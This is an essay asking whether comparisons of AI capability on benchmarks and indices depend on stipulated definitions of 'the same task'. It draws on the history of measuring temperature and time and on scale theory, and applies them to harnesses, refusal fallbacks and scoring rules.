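# Whether comparisons of AI capability depend on how "the same task" is defined

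## What a comparison of AI capabilities claims

A comparison of AI capability is a claim that one AI system can do more than another, or can do the same things better. Developers make such comparisons when they release a product, buyers use them to choose one, and forecasters combine them into trends. Nearly all of them are based on tests. Someone gives two systems a set of problems, marks the answers and compares the marks. To draw a conclusion about the systems, someone must also decide that both took the same test and what a difference in marks means. How much of the comparison is fact about the systems, and how much comes from those decisions? Scientists and philosophers argued over the same question about temperature, length and human sensation long before there were AI systems to test, and much of what they worked out also applies to AI.

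Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (November 2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, beating the previous record of 169 set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The index combines results from many tests into a single scale of general capability. Epoch AI, the research group that runs it, likens it to an IQ test.

People can use that pair of numbers to make three claims, each stronger than the last. The first is that Fable 5.2 scored higher on this index, which anyone can check against the published figures. The second is that Fable 5.2 is the more capable model. This claim is about the model rather than the index, so it should hold when other people give both models different work. The third is about how far ahead Fable 5.2 is, whether by a lot, a little, or a quarter of the gap between GPT-5 (150 on the index) and the older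 Claude 3.5 Sonnet (130).

Evidence for one of these claims can leave the next one open. When GPT-6 Astra took the lead on the index, Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* broke the result down by subject. Astra then scored 166 overall, against 164 for Claude Fable 5.1. (Epoch AI fits the index to all its data at once, so a model's score can change as new results come in.) Astra scored a record 170 on math tests, but on software engineering tests it scored 164 to Fable 5.1's 167. Astra did lead overall, but a programmer who concluded that it was also better at software engineering would have been wrong, at least by those tests.

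Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models, including Fable 5.2 and a newer version of Astra, on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard that Epoch AI sets for its employees, not even the two models at the top of the index. This result doesn't contradict the ranking, but it does mean that a record score doesn't establish how much a model can do.

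Claims about amount matter because people build trends on them. Epoch AI also reports that the top score on the index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models (models that work through a problem at length before answering) appeared. For models without that feature, the figure is 6 points a year. Concluding that progress has been more than twice as fast with reasoning models assumes that a point represents the same gain in capability everywhere on the scale.

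### Models, tests and scores

A *model* is the trained network that turns an input into an output. A *system* is everything that produces the answers a user or tester sees, including the model and any filters, tools and backup models around it.

The difference caused trouble for testers of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. When Anthropic's safeguards flagged a prompt sent through the programming interface that most testers used, the system refused to answer. A tester could then count the task as a failure or have another model, Claude Opus 4.8, attempt it. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, some testers chose a "pure" evaluation, meant to exclude the influence of Opus 4.8, and others chose a "practical" one that included refusals and fallbacks. The testing company Artificial Analysis recorded fallbacks on roughly 8 percent of the tasks in its composite index, so a different model produced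 those answers credited to Fable 5. On AA-Omniscience, a benchmark that tracks both correct answers and hallucinations, Artificial Analysis (2026) put the share at 9 percent. Neither method is wrong, but the first evaluates the model and the second evaluates the system, and it is seldom clear which of these a published score reflects.

An *item* is one question or problem in a test. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of items with a rule for scoring the answers. A *harness* is everything around the model during a test: the wording of the prompt, the tools, the program that extracts the final answer from the model's text, the number of retries, and the limits on time or spending. The line between system and harness blurs because tools can come from the developer or the tester. Developers know that the harness matters. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, quotes Anthropic's announcement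 that Fable 5.2 beat other leading models "run on the same harness" on RoboDojo, a benchmark in which an AI controls a simulated two-armed robot. Anthropic also wrote that Fable 5.2 beat most systems built specifically to control robots, but did not say that those systems ran on the same harness.

A *score* is the number that a benchmark's rule assigns to a system's answers. It is often the share of items the system got right. On other benchmarks, a judge looks at finished work, and the verdicts become a rating. Mowshowitz observes that Fable 5.2 still trailed another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5.5, on two judged benchmarks but was far ahead on some others.

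*Capability* is what a system is able to do, and it can't be observed directly. A score is evidence of capability, but sometimes poor evidence, because a system that refuses an item may get no credit even if it could have found the answer. This ordinary way of talking assumes that a capability exists before a test measures it. Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, argues instead that what counts as AI capability depends on the measurement procedures and scales people choose. Perrier proposes starting from a relation between systems, "is at least as capable as", and asking when numbers can faithfully represent it.

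### Four kinds of scale

In 1932 the British Association appointed a committee to consider whether human sensation could be measured. Its 19 members were still divided when they delivered their final report in 1940. One of them held that a law relating the strength of a sensation to the strength of its stimulus was meaningless until someone explained what it would mean to add two sensations together. The committee had been arguing over a scale of loudness devised by Stevens, a Harvard psychologist. In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, Stevens (1946) treated the disagreement as one about the meaning of "measurement". He proposed to use the word broadly, for any assignment of numerals to things according to rules. Different rules produce different kinds of scale, which he distinguished by the changes someone could make to all the numbers without spoiling their use.

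| Scale | What the numbers record | Allowed transformation | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Same or different | Any one-to-one swap of labels | Football players' numbers |
| Ordinal | Also the order | Any change that preserves order | Hardness of minerals |
| Interval | Also the equality of differences | x′ = ax + b, with a > 0 | Temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit |
| Ratio | Also the equality of ratios | x′ = ax, with a > 0 | Length |

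Football shirt numbers only distinguish players, so a team could swap its 7 and its 10 without losing information, as long as no two players shared a number. The hardness scale for minerals runs from 1 for the softest to 10 for the hardest, but only the order matters, so a geologist could relabel the hardest mineral 400 and the scale would still be accurate. We can move the zero of a temperature scale (add b) and change the size of its degrees (multiply by a), but we can't stretch only part of the scale. Length has a true zero, so we can change only the unit, as when a tailor multiplies inches by 2.54 to get centimeters.

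Where a test score belongs in this scheme depends on what it is used to measure. As a count of correct answers, it is on a ratio scale: 80 right answers are twice as many as 40. As a measure of ability it is much weaker, since nothing guarantees that going from 40 to 50 takes as much extra ability as going from 80 to 90. In a later version of the table, published in 1959 and reproduced in *S. S. Stevens Revisited*, Stevens listed raw scores as ordinal, alongside street numbers. He put standard scores, which give a person's distance from the group average in units of the group's spread, under interval scales with a question mark. Stevens had already written in 1946 that psychologists assess intelligence on ordinal scales that "try to approximate interval scales".

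### Which statements survive a change of numbers

Measurement theorists call a statement about measured things *meaningful* if it stays true or stays false under every transformation that the scale allows. A statement can be meaningful in this technical sense and still be false. It is meaningless if its truth depends on which of several equally good sets of numbers someone chose, even if readers can understand it.

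Temperature is the standard example. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* points out, 60 is twice 30, but an object at 60 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as one at 30. The formula F = (9/5)C + 32 converts these temperatures to 140 and 86 degrees Fahrenheit, which changes the ratio from 2 to about 1.6. Ratios between temperature rises stay the same. A rise from 20 to 40 degrees Celsius is twice a rise from 10 to 20, and it is still twice as large in Fahrenheit, where the first rise is 36 degrees (68 to 104) and the second is 18 (50 to 68).

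The algebra is short. Under x′ = ax + b, a ratio of two values becomes (ax₁ + b)/(ax₂ + b), and for two different values this equals the old ratio only if b is zero. In a ratio of two differences the b cancels within each difference and the a cancels between them:

(x′₁ − x′₂)/(x′₃ − x′₄) = a(x₁ − x₂)/a(x₃ − x₄) = (x₁ − x₂)/(x₃ − x₄)

So "twice the rise" is meaningful on an interval scale, but "twice as hot" is not. On an ordinal scale neither is meaningful, and neither are many everyday uses of scores, such as comparing averages. Suppose a judge grades answers from 1 to 5, and only the order of the grades means anything. System A earns two 3s, and system B earns a 1 and a 4. A has the higher average, 3 against 2.5. If we relabel the top two grades, 4 and 5, as 8 and 9, the order of the grades stays the same, but B now has the higher average, 4.5 against 3.

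Stevens did not want to ban averages of this sort, and granted that the "illegal" practice often led to fruitful results. Later users of the scheme were stricter, and statisticians objected. Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, complain that people were designing statistical software around the four types without having answered criticisms as old as the types. They may well be right about software, but even if the scale types are a bad guide to choosing a statistic, they can still be useful for checking what someone commits to by saying that one system is far ahead of another.

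Epoch AI writes that the absolute values on its index are meaningless by themselves, and that it set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 to put the numbers in a convenient range. If it had chosen 30 and 50 instead, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra would score 74 and 69. Fable 5.2 is 3 percent ahead on the published numbers and 7 percent ahead on the shifted ones, so "3 percent more capable" is not meaningful. Epoch AI also says that the scale is linear, so in theory a jump from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. If that is right, the index is an interval scale in Stevens's terms, and Fable 5.2's lead over GPT-6 Astra is a quarter of the distance between GPT-5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whatever two numbers Epoch AI picks for its reference models.

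### How much is chosen

At the end of the 1946 paper, Stevens recommended a committee member's definition of measurement, on which people assign numerals to things "so as to represent facts and conventions about them". The difficulty is telling the conventions from the facts. A *stipulation* is a choice that evidence does not force but that must be made before a comparison can be true or false. It differs from ordinary uncertainty. In Epoch AI's figures, Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 144.6, with a 90 percent interval from 142.6 to 147.3, and OpenAI's o3 scores 147.1, with an interval from 145.3 to 148.5. The intervals overlap, and more testing could narrow them. But testing could not settle whether GPT-5 should be 150 or 50, because that choice is a stipulation.

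The thesis that comparisons of capability depend on stipulation has a weak, a moderate and a strong version. The weak version says that people choose only the unit and the zero point, and that everything else, including the relative sizes of the gaps between systems, is fact. Hardly anyone would dispute that people choose at least this much. Under this version, the comparison of Fable 5.2 with GPT-6 Astra still holds except for the "3 percent", which depends on the chosen zero point.

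The moderate form of the thesis is that people also choose the sizes of the differences. Evidence may show that Fable 5.2 is ahead, but the size of its lead depends on which of several order-preserving scales people adopt. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, rates a model by its time horizon, which is roughly the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they take people. Epoch AI notes that when it launched the index, a gain of 5 points appeared to go with a doubling of the time horizon. As an illustration, if this held all along the scale, the time horizon would double four times from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5, from 1 unit of time to 16, a gain of 15 units. GPT-6 Astra would be at about 223 units and Fable 5.2 at about 446. Both scales put the four models in the same order, but the gap between GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.2 is a quarter of the earlier gap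 on the index and about fifteen times as large in time horizon.

The strong form applies the thesis to the ranking of systems as well. Two people could agree about every answer that every system ever gave and still rank the systems in opposite orders, because they disagree about which tests count as the same task or which harness is fair, and neither would be mistaken. Conventionalism is the philosophical view that agreement settles some parts of measurement beyond the choice of units. The moderate and strong forms are therefore conventionalist, but the weak form is not.

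A difference between two rankings does not by itself establish the strong form. Lee's breakdown put GPT-6 Astra ahead in math and Claude Fable 5.1 ahead in software engineering, and those results are compatible, just as one runner can be faster over a mile and another over a hundred yards. The strong form applies only if someone wants a single verdict on which model is more capable and no evidence settles how to weigh math against software engineering.

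## Fact and convention in measurement

The idea that people choose the sizes of differences, as well as the units, comes from physics, and thermometers are the simplest way to see it. Fill one with mercury, another with alcohol and a third with water. Mark each one 0 in melting ice and 100 in boiling water, divide the space between the marks into 100 equal degrees, and put all three into a series of baths, each hotter than the last. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture notes on the philosopher Hasok Chang's 2004 book of the same name, gives readings that differ by as much as 24 degrees:

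| Bath | Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melting ice | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cool | 25 | 22 | 5 |
| Warm | 50 | 44 | 26 |
| Hot | 75 | 70 | 57 |
| Boiling water | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The three thermometers put the baths in the same order, from cool to hot, but give different temperature gaps between them. On the mercury thermometer, the gap between the cool and warm baths equals the gap between the warm and hot ones. The gaps are 22 and 26 degrees on the alcohol thermometer, and 21 and 31 on the water thermometer.

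It seems that a thermometer should use a liquid that expands evenly as it gets hotter. To find out which liquid does, we would have to know its temperature at each stage, and for that we would need a thermometer we already trusted. Chang calls this the problem of nomic (lawlike) measurement. We can't observe a quantity X, such as temperature, so we infer it from a quantity Y that we can observe, such as the height of a column of liquid. The inference needs a law, X = f(Y), and to test the law we would need values of X obtained some other way.

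In 1772 Jean-André De Luc, a Genevan natural philosopher, thought he had found another way to choose between thermometers. He reasoned that a mixture of equal amounts of freezing and boiling water should be halfway between them in temperature, or 40 on his scale of 0 to 80. His mercury thermometer read 38.6, his alcohol thermometer 33.7 and his water thermometer 19.2, so he chose mercury. But his calculation assumed that water needs the same amount of heat for each degree of warming. John Dalton objected in 1808 that the mixtures were of little use until someone had settled whether this was true, and it is hard to see how anyone could do that without a thermometer.

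### Even expansion and equal hours

The physicist Ernst Mach, in *Critique of the Concept of Temperature*, argued that there was no fact to discover about whether a substance expands uniformly. The French experimenters Pierre Dulong and Alexis Petit had remarked in 1817 on how far glass departs from uniform expansion, and Mach asked what criterion anyone could use to judge this. In his view, hot and cold states exist in nature, but temperature is a number that people assign to them by choosing a property to watch (usually volume), a substance to watch it in, and a rule for turning volumes into numbers.

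The choice of rule is the easiest to overlook. On the usual gas scale, equal steps of temperature are equal increases in the pressure of a gas that cannot expand. Dalton counted equal ratios of pressure as equal steps instead, and Mach saw not "the slightest objection" to that. Suppose we number temperatures in Dalton's way but keep 0 for melting ice and 100 for boiling water. If p₀ is the pressure at 0, the ordinary rule gives a pressure of p₀(1 + t/273) at t degrees. A bath at 50 on the ordinary scale then comes out at

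100 × ln(1 + 50/273) / ln(1 + 100/273) ≈ 53.9

so warming from ice to this bath is now a larger step than warming from the bath to boiling. Absolute zero disappears too. The ordinary scale stops at −273, where the pressure would be nothing, but on Dalton's scale the numbers run down forever as the pressure shrinks. Mach warned against treating a property of the numbers as a property of heat. He did allow that the numbers tell us the order of thermal states. So his conventionalism covers the sizes of differences and leaves the ranking alone.

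The mathematician Henri Poincaré asked the same question about clocks. In *The Measure of Time* (1898), he asked what it means to say that as much time passes from noon to one as from two to three. We can't lay one hour beside another, so physicists assumed that the beats of a pendulum were equal. But heat and air resistance disturb pendulums, so they corrected their clocks by the rotation of the earth. Astronomers then suspected that the tides were slowing this rotation. Part of their evidence was that the moon seemed to be speeding up more than Newton's law permits, as it would if the earth's rotation, used as a clock, were slowing.

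Poincaré argued that when astronomers call the earth's rotation slow, they are implicitly using a new definition of time, chosen so that Newton's law and the conservation of energy hold. Someone who measured time differently could describe all the same experiments, but with more complicated laws. He concluded that "there is not one way of measuring time more true than another", and that the usual way is only more convenient.

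Unlike Mach, Poincaré extended this to the order of events. In 1572 the astronomer Tycho Brahe saw a new star. Its light had taken at least 200 years to arrive, so the explosion that produced it happened before Columbus reached America. Poincaré held that this "before" has no meaning until people adopt a rule for comparing distant times, such as the rule that light travels equally fast in all directions. He made a similar argument about geometry. Two circles are equal if you can move one onto the other without deforming it, but in *L'espace et ses trois dimensions* he wrote that nobody can give a good reason for calling the move free of deformation. Followers of Euclid and users of a rival geometry would disagree about which motions are free of it.

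### The rod and the undetectable force

The best-known form of this problem comes from Hans Reichenbach's *The Philosophy of Space & Time* (1958), a translation of a German book from the 1920s. In his example, people live on a huge sheet of glass that is flat except for a hump in the middle, and they discover the hump by measuring distances with rods. Light from overhead casts the shadows of their rods onto a flat opaque plane below. Other people live on that plane, where a force changes the length of every object so that it always matches the corresponding shadow. Their measurements match those of the people on the glass, so they conclude that their surface also has a hump.

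They could discover their mistake if the force were heat, because heat affects different materials differently. Copper rods would give them a different geometry from wooden rods. Reichenbach called this kind of force differential. He called a force universal if it affects all materials in the same way and no wall can keep it out. No comparison of rods would reveal a universal force, since all the rods would change together. The people on the plane would then have as much right as the people on the glass to say that the hump was real and that the others lived with an illusion.

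To say which surface really has the hump, we would have to know which distances are equal, and that depends on whether a rod keeps its length when we carry it from place to place. Reichenbach thought that no measurement could tell us whether it does. He thought we have to adopt an answer as a *coordinative definition*, an untested rule that links a theoretical quantity to a procedure for measuring it. Once we have adopted the rule, the shape of the surface is an empirical matter, and people measuring it with rods can get it wrong.

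Reichenbach gave convention a more modest role than Poincaré did. Poincaré had wanted people to choose the geometry by convention. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hans Reichenbach (1891—1953)*, Reichenbach held that observation tests physics, coordinating definitions and geometry together, and that the geometry that survives the test is non-Euclidean.

### Units, intervals and separate quantities

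The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Measurement in Science* distinguishes the choice of units, which everyone agrees is conventional, from less trivial matters. The dispute is over whether those matters are also conventional, such as whether two temperature intervals are equal.

Converting the mercury readings to Fahrenheit would keep the two middle steps equal, but switching from mercury to alcohol turns them into 22 and 26 degrees. No change of zero and unit can make equal steps unequal. A free choice of units therefore supports only the weak form of the thesis about AI, while the moderate form requires a free choice of something like the liquid in the thermometer.

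A more drastic solution is to deny that the thermometers disagree. The physicist Percy Bridgman proposed in 1927 that a quantity is whatever a given operation measures, a view known as operationalism. *Old and New Problems in Philosophy of Measurement* (Tal 2013) explains that, on this view, length measured with rulers and length measured by timing electromagnetic pulses would, strictly speaking, be two quantities, "length-1" and "length-2". Mercury and alcohol thermometers would likewise measure different temperatures. In AI, every benchmark would define its own capability, so two benchmarks could never contradict each other.

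If a quantity is defined by the operation that measures it, as operationalism holds, no instrument can be wrong about its own quantity. A broken thermometer would correctly measure the quantity defined by its own readings, and a benchmark with a wrong answer key would correctly measure agreement with that key. We also could not say that a new instrument measures the old quantity better. Bridgman allowed people to use one name when two operations agree within experimental error, and he later stopped claiming that operationalism was a complete theory of meaning.

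Brian Ellis, who wrote on measurement in the 1960s, suggested a looser rule, under which two independent procedures measure the same quantity if they always put things in the same order under the same conditions. The three thermometers all measure temperature by that rule, even though they give different intervals. The rule would also split AI capability into more than one quantity, since GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 on math tests and trailed it on software engineering tests.

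### How experiments narrow the choice

The main reply to conventionalism comes from people who studied how scientists chose their standards. Chang's chief example is Henri Victor Regnault, a French experimenter of the 1840s. *How scientists made temperature measurable* (Granados Mateo, 2026) describes how Regnault gave up trying to prove that any thermometer was true and asked an easier question, whether thermometers of the same type agree with each other.

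Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass did not agree with one another, because the glass expands along with the mercury and each kind expands differently. When Regnault's air thermometer read 350 degrees, a mercury thermometer made of Choisy-le-Roi crystal read 360.5 and one made of ordinary glass read 354. He then built two air thermometers and filled one with much denser air than the other. Up to about 340 degrees, their readings never differed by more than 0.3 degrees.

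Regnault could do this without knowing the true temperature of anything. He needed only what Chang calls the principle of single value, that a real property has no more than one value in a given situation. If two mercury thermometers give different readings in the same bath, at least one must be wrong. He even used mercury thermometers inside his apparatus, to correct for the air in its thin connecting tubes. This did little harm, because the tubes held so little air and because he was checking whether the final readings agreed.

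Even the fixed points of thermometers were hard to establish. When the Royal Society appointed a committee on thermometers in 1776, the boiling points marked on the best instruments differed by several degrees Fahrenheit. De Luc spent four weeks shaking a flask of water to remove the air, and the water then reached 112.2°C before it boiled explosively. Boiling water was therefore a poor standard, and scientists eventually found that the steam above it, at a fixed pressure, was a much better one.

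Chang calls the general pattern *epistemic iteration*. People start from a standard that they can't fully justify, use it to build a better one, and then use the better one to correct the first. Thermometry began with the feeling of hot and cold. People noticed that liquids expanded in rough agreement with the feeling, and made instruments that showed this expansion. *Epistemic loops and measurement realism* (Isaac, 2019) gives the example of a cave that feels warmer in winter than in summer, although the instruments show the opposite. People came to believe the instruments, and used them to correct the feeling that had first justified them.

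Timekeepers still work this way. The official second is 9,192,631,770 periods of a particular transition in the cesium atom at absolute zero. Nobody can run a clock at absolute zero, so scientists correct the readings by calculation. Isaac summarizes Tal's study of how they then produce Coordinated Universal Time. They average the readings of many atomic clocks after the fact, giving more weight to clocks that have stayed close to earlier averages. This judges the clocks against averages they helped produce, but the method also requires the clocks to keep agreeing, which a committee can't bring about by decision.

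People decide which atom defines the second. Scientific American's *Is It Time to Redefine Time?* points out that newer clocks already outperform cesium ones, but none of them can give a more accurate second while cesium defines it. The 2024 roadmap for a new definition limits the choice to candidates that have passed certain tests, which require, among other things, that at least three clocks at different institutions measure the new standard. A timeline by Kirkland records a comparison of optical clocks across six countries in June 2025 and gives 2030 as the target for a possible change.

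I think this history refutes the version of conventionalism on which any fluid would have done as well as any other and scientists chose between them for convenience, because mercury failed a test that air passed. Tal adds that conventionalists saw changes of standard as sudden and arbitrary, whereas the real changes were gradual and kept much of what came before. A theory of measurement has to explain why we call the newer clocks better, and saying that we agreed to call them better doesn't explain it.

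Mach's point about the numbering rule still holds, though. If two air thermometers agree in ordinary degrees, they will still agree after we convert both readings to Dalton's scale, because we apply the same formula to both. The same is true of any other formula that preserves the order. Regnault could therefore use his test to choose air over mercury, but not to show that the step from 0 to 50 is as large as the step from 50 to 100. According to the NYU notes, too, Regnault never established that air expands linearly with temperature. Physicists later justified the ordinary rule by theory, since an ideal gas behaves in a simple linear way with absolute temperature. Poincaré could reply that they had again picked whatever kept the laws simple. A realist, who thinks temperature has true values whether or not anyone measures it, would accept the same experiments as Poincaré but answer that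 the laws are simple because physicists found the right quantity.

Checking whether instruments agree also may not single out one type. Several types of thermometer might each give consistent readings but disagree with the others, or no type might be consistent. And instruments can agree before anyone has a good reason to trust them. The potter Josiah Wedgwood measured the heat of furnaces by how much pieces of clay shrank. Chang writes that the scales Wedgwood's critics preferred were as poorly established as his, and that their main strength was "their agreement with each other".

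Isaac thinks that agreement between measurements can be much stronger evidence when the methods rest on different assumptions. In the early twentieth century, Jean Perrin estimated the number of particles in a mole, a fixed amount of substance, from the jittering of tiny grains in a fluid. Robert Millikan got a similar value from the electric charge on drops of oil, where the jittering was only a nuisance. Neither method assumed the number, so for Isaac the match is evidence of something in the world that does not depend on anyone's interests. That seems right to me for physical constants. Tal doubts that questionnaires about well-being can improve in the way thermometers did, partly because deciding what well-being is involves ethics. Whether tests of AI capability can improve in that way remains open.

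### The argument about AI

When developers compare two models, they carry a benchmark from one to the other, much as Reichenbach's people carried their rods. They assume that it is still the same test when a different model takes it. That assumption looks like a coordinative definition, and it leads to the following argument:

1. To compare the capabilities of two AI systems is to compare their performance on the same task.
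2. Observation alone does not settle what counts as the same task.
3. Different admissible answers to that question give different comparisons.
4. So a comparison of capability holds only relative to a stipulation.

The first premise is hard to deny. Getting 90 percent on an easy exam doesn't make a system more capable than one that gets 80 percent on a hard exam. Converting the two scores to a common scale requires a judgment about how the exams relate.

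The reason for the second premise is that no two runs of a test are identical. They differ in the time of day, the computer, the model's random choices, and often the prompt and the tools. A complete record would list all of these differences, but we could not determine from it which ones make it a different task and which we may ignore. Ignoring some of them means adopting a rule of *task equivalence*, the relation between two tests that count as the same task for the purpose of a comparison. People may have good reasons for choosing one rule over another, but the record does not contain those reasons.

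An invented case, based on the trouble with Claude Fable 5's refusals, illustrates the third premise. Systems A and B are given the same 100 problems. A solves 80, fails 10 and refuses 10, and a backup model solves 8 of the refused ones. B solves 84 and refuses none. B wins by 84 to 80 if the task is to answer the problems without help from another model, but A wins by 88 to 84 if the task is to get answers from the product as the company sells it.

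A definition of a task is admissible only if neither the evidence nor the purpose of the comparison rules it out. A tester could define the task so that only A's answers count, and A would always win, but we would learn nothing about the two systems. Evidence can also change which definitions are admissible. Before Regnault's experiments, mercury and air were both reasonable choices, and afterwards mercury was not. If experiments could similarly eliminate all but one definition of an AI task, the third premise would be false for that comparison. It would also be false if several definitions remained and all gave the same result.

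Reichenbach's two kinds of force help show which choices deserve attention. If a badly worded prompt lowered every model's score by the same number of points, testers could not detect the effect by comparing the models, but it would not change the models' ranking or the gaps between their scores either. A prompt that hurts one model and helps another is more like heat. Testers can detect its effect by running both models with that prompt and another, though they still have to decide which prompt to use for the official score.

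A critic could accept all four steps and answer that they have nothing to do with convention. Suppose Ana beats Beth over 100 meters, and Beth beats Ana over 1,500. The question of who is faster has no answer until someone names a distance. But "Ana is faster over 100 meters" is a fact, and no agreement among spectators could make it false. The comparison is relative to a distance without being conventional. Similarly, it is a fact that A solves fewer problems than B without a backup model and more with one, and nobody stipulated either result.

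I think this objection is correct about comparisons that state their conditions, which are as factual as the result of a race. But Mach could say the same about temperature, since it is also a fact that two steps are equal by a mercury thermometer. A sprinter's coach wants to know about 100 meters in particular, whereas people measuring temperature wanted to know about heat and had no special interest in mercury, so that fact didn't satisfy them.

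How much the definition of a task matters depends on what the comparison is for. A company that plans to run one kind of job, with its own tools and its own rule about refusals, can include these conditions in its question, and there will be a fact about which model does better. Someone who says only that one model is more capable is making a broader claim. That claim may still be factual, if the same model wins under every admissible definition of the task. If different models win under different definitions, the speaker has picked a definition, perhaps without noticing.

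Even "over 100 meters" leaves out conditions such as wind. Officials do not accept a 100-meter record if the tailwind exceeded 2 meters per second. Wind hardly matters when Ana and Beth run side by side, since it pushes both of them, but it does matter when comparing their times from different days. Officials chose the exact limit, but wind affects times whatever limit they choose. According to notes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a concept needs a fixed rule before people can apply it consistently, but having such a rule does not by itself make conventionalism true. Different testers often test AI systems on different days and with different tools, so a claim about which system did better needs to include much more than the benchmark's name.

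## What makes two tests the same task

Suppose two classes sit the same maths paper, marked with the same answer key, but only one class may use calculators. One class has to do long division, and the other has to press the right buttons. Barack and Jaegle (2022), in *Extended Intelligence*, use a similar example to argue that a change of context can change the task, because using a calculator requires different mental operations. A teacher who cares only about the answers could reply that both classes took the same exam in different ways. The argument about AI needs the premise that observation alone can't settle this kind of disagreement.

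### A task as a list of parts

An observer could write down everything that happened in both classrooms. The description divides into six parts, and a test of an AI model has the same six:

| Part | In a maths exam | In a test of an AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs and how testers sample them | The questions, and how the examiner picked them | The items, and where they came from |
| Permitted outputs | A number, with or without working | Free text, a single letter or a finished file |
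| Scoring rule | Marks for the answer only, or for the method too | Exact match, partial credit or a judge's verdict |
| Instructions and examples | The front page of the paper | The prompt and any worked examples |
| Tools | Calculator, formula sheet | Code, web search |
| Time and compute | Two hours | Limits on answer length, retries and spending |

Researchers who test AI draw up similar lists, but they disagree about where the task ends. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, describe a task as a mapping from inputs to outputs, and they list prompts, tools and metrics under other headings. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, write the score of a model m as

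S(m) = A(E(I(m, P(D))))

where D is the set of questions, P turns them into prompts, I runs the model, E extracts and scores its answers, and A combines the scores. They then standardized the prompts, length limits and scoring rules of eight cybersecurity benchmarks, and wrote that this changed "the evaluation procedure, not the task itself", since the questions, the reference answers and the intended capability stayed the same.

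In *IB²*, by contrast, Stenstrom, Vasantharajan and Sathianathan (2026) count even the provider that hosts the model as part of what they test. They work for a company, Iterate.ai, and want to know how AI systems perform in business use. Some of their tasks need 13 images in one request, and one provider accepted only 4. They therefore treat the same model on two providers as two systems, and do not use one system's score for the other.

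These researchers disagree about which parts of a test count. Let t₁ to t₆ be the parts of one test and u₁ to u₆ the parts of another, and let K be the set of parts that count. The two tests are the same task relative to K if tᵢ = uᵢ for every part i in K. With six parts, there are 2⁶ = 64 possible sets. The two classes took different exams if K includes tools and the same exam if it doesn't. We could learn every tᵢ and uᵢ from a complete record of both classrooms, but we would still have to choose K.

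K should cover only the conditions around the thing we want to compare. *What Can a Leaderboard Certify?* (2026) separates fair comparison from equivalence in this way, using two programs that write literature reviews, AutoSurvey and LiRA. A comparison of their writing is fair if the conditions around the writing stage match, even if the programs write very differently. They did write very differently. On a measure of how far two stages differ, they were about 0.51 apart in writing, or half the full scale, and 0.07 apart in finding sources.

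Evaluators also choose whether to compare models alone or models combined with their scaffolds (harnesses). *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) reports that estimates of a leaderboard's reliability depend on which of the two it ranks.

### Five criteria and four cases

A tester needs some reason for putting a part in K or leaving it out. Two tests might be the same task because they use the same items, because the same function links questions to correct answers, or because they share a way of scoring and sampling. Or they might be the same because they make the same *auxiliary demands*, meaning whatever a test requires beyond the ability of interest, or because they serve the same practical goal. These criteria disagree about quite ordinary cases:

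| Criterion | Calculator allowed or banned | Choice read from text or from probabilities | English question or its translation | New questions from the same source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same items | Same | Same | Different | Different |
| Same input-output function | Same | Same | Different | Same |
| Same scoring and sampling | Same | Different | Same | Same |
| Same auxiliary demands | Different | Different | Different | Same |
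| Same practical goal | Depends on the goal | Depends on the goal | Depends on the goal | Same |

Using the same multiple-choice questions does not guarantee that two tests set the same task, because the tests can allow different outputs. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text. A tester can let the model write an answer and look for its choice there, or can take whichever option letter has the highest probability. *A Study on Large Language Models' Limitations in Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2024) points out that the probability method always produces a choice, even when all four letters are very unlikely. A model that writes its answer can refuse or ramble instead.

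The two methods can also rank models differently. *Look at the Text* (2024) gives results for four small models on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Gemma-7b ranked last, with 30.2, when scored by the probability of its first piece of text, but second, with 50.8, when scored by its written answers. Option probability can itself be measured in different ways. According to *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?* (2025), a tester can give the model all the options and compare the probabilities of the letters, or give it only the question and compare the probabilities of the answer texts. Without the alternatives, the model can't work by elimination. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026) uses both methods within one benchmark, scoring models with public weights by probabilities and closed models, whose developers don't reveal the probabilities, by written answers.

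The same-items criterion is also too strict. A learner who fails a driving test need not retake it on the same roads with the same traffic. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) compared a public set of tasks with a held-out set and found that models ranked in nearly the same order on both. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.87, and the scores differed by 2.7 points on average.

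A function from questions to correct answers can cover new questions too, but a finite list of questions doesn't determine the function. If an exam contains only the inputs 0 and 2, with the answers 0 and 4, it could be a test of doubling or of squaring. Defining a task by this function also ignores how the answers are reached, so an exam taken with a calculator counts as the same task as one taken without. And an English question and its translation count as different inputs because their text differs.

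Including scoring and sampling in the definition fixes some of this. Adding one-digit numbers and adding twelve-digit numbers use the same function but are hardly the same test, so *Universal Psychometrics Tasks* (2015) specifies an addition task partly by how the tester draws the numbers. Scoring rules also matter. Berriche and colleagues found two pairs of similar cybersecurity tasks on which the same ten models ranked quite differently, with rank correlations (tau) of only 0.29 and 0.24. They attributed this largely to differences in whether the tasks gave partial credit and how they scored alternative names for the same thing.

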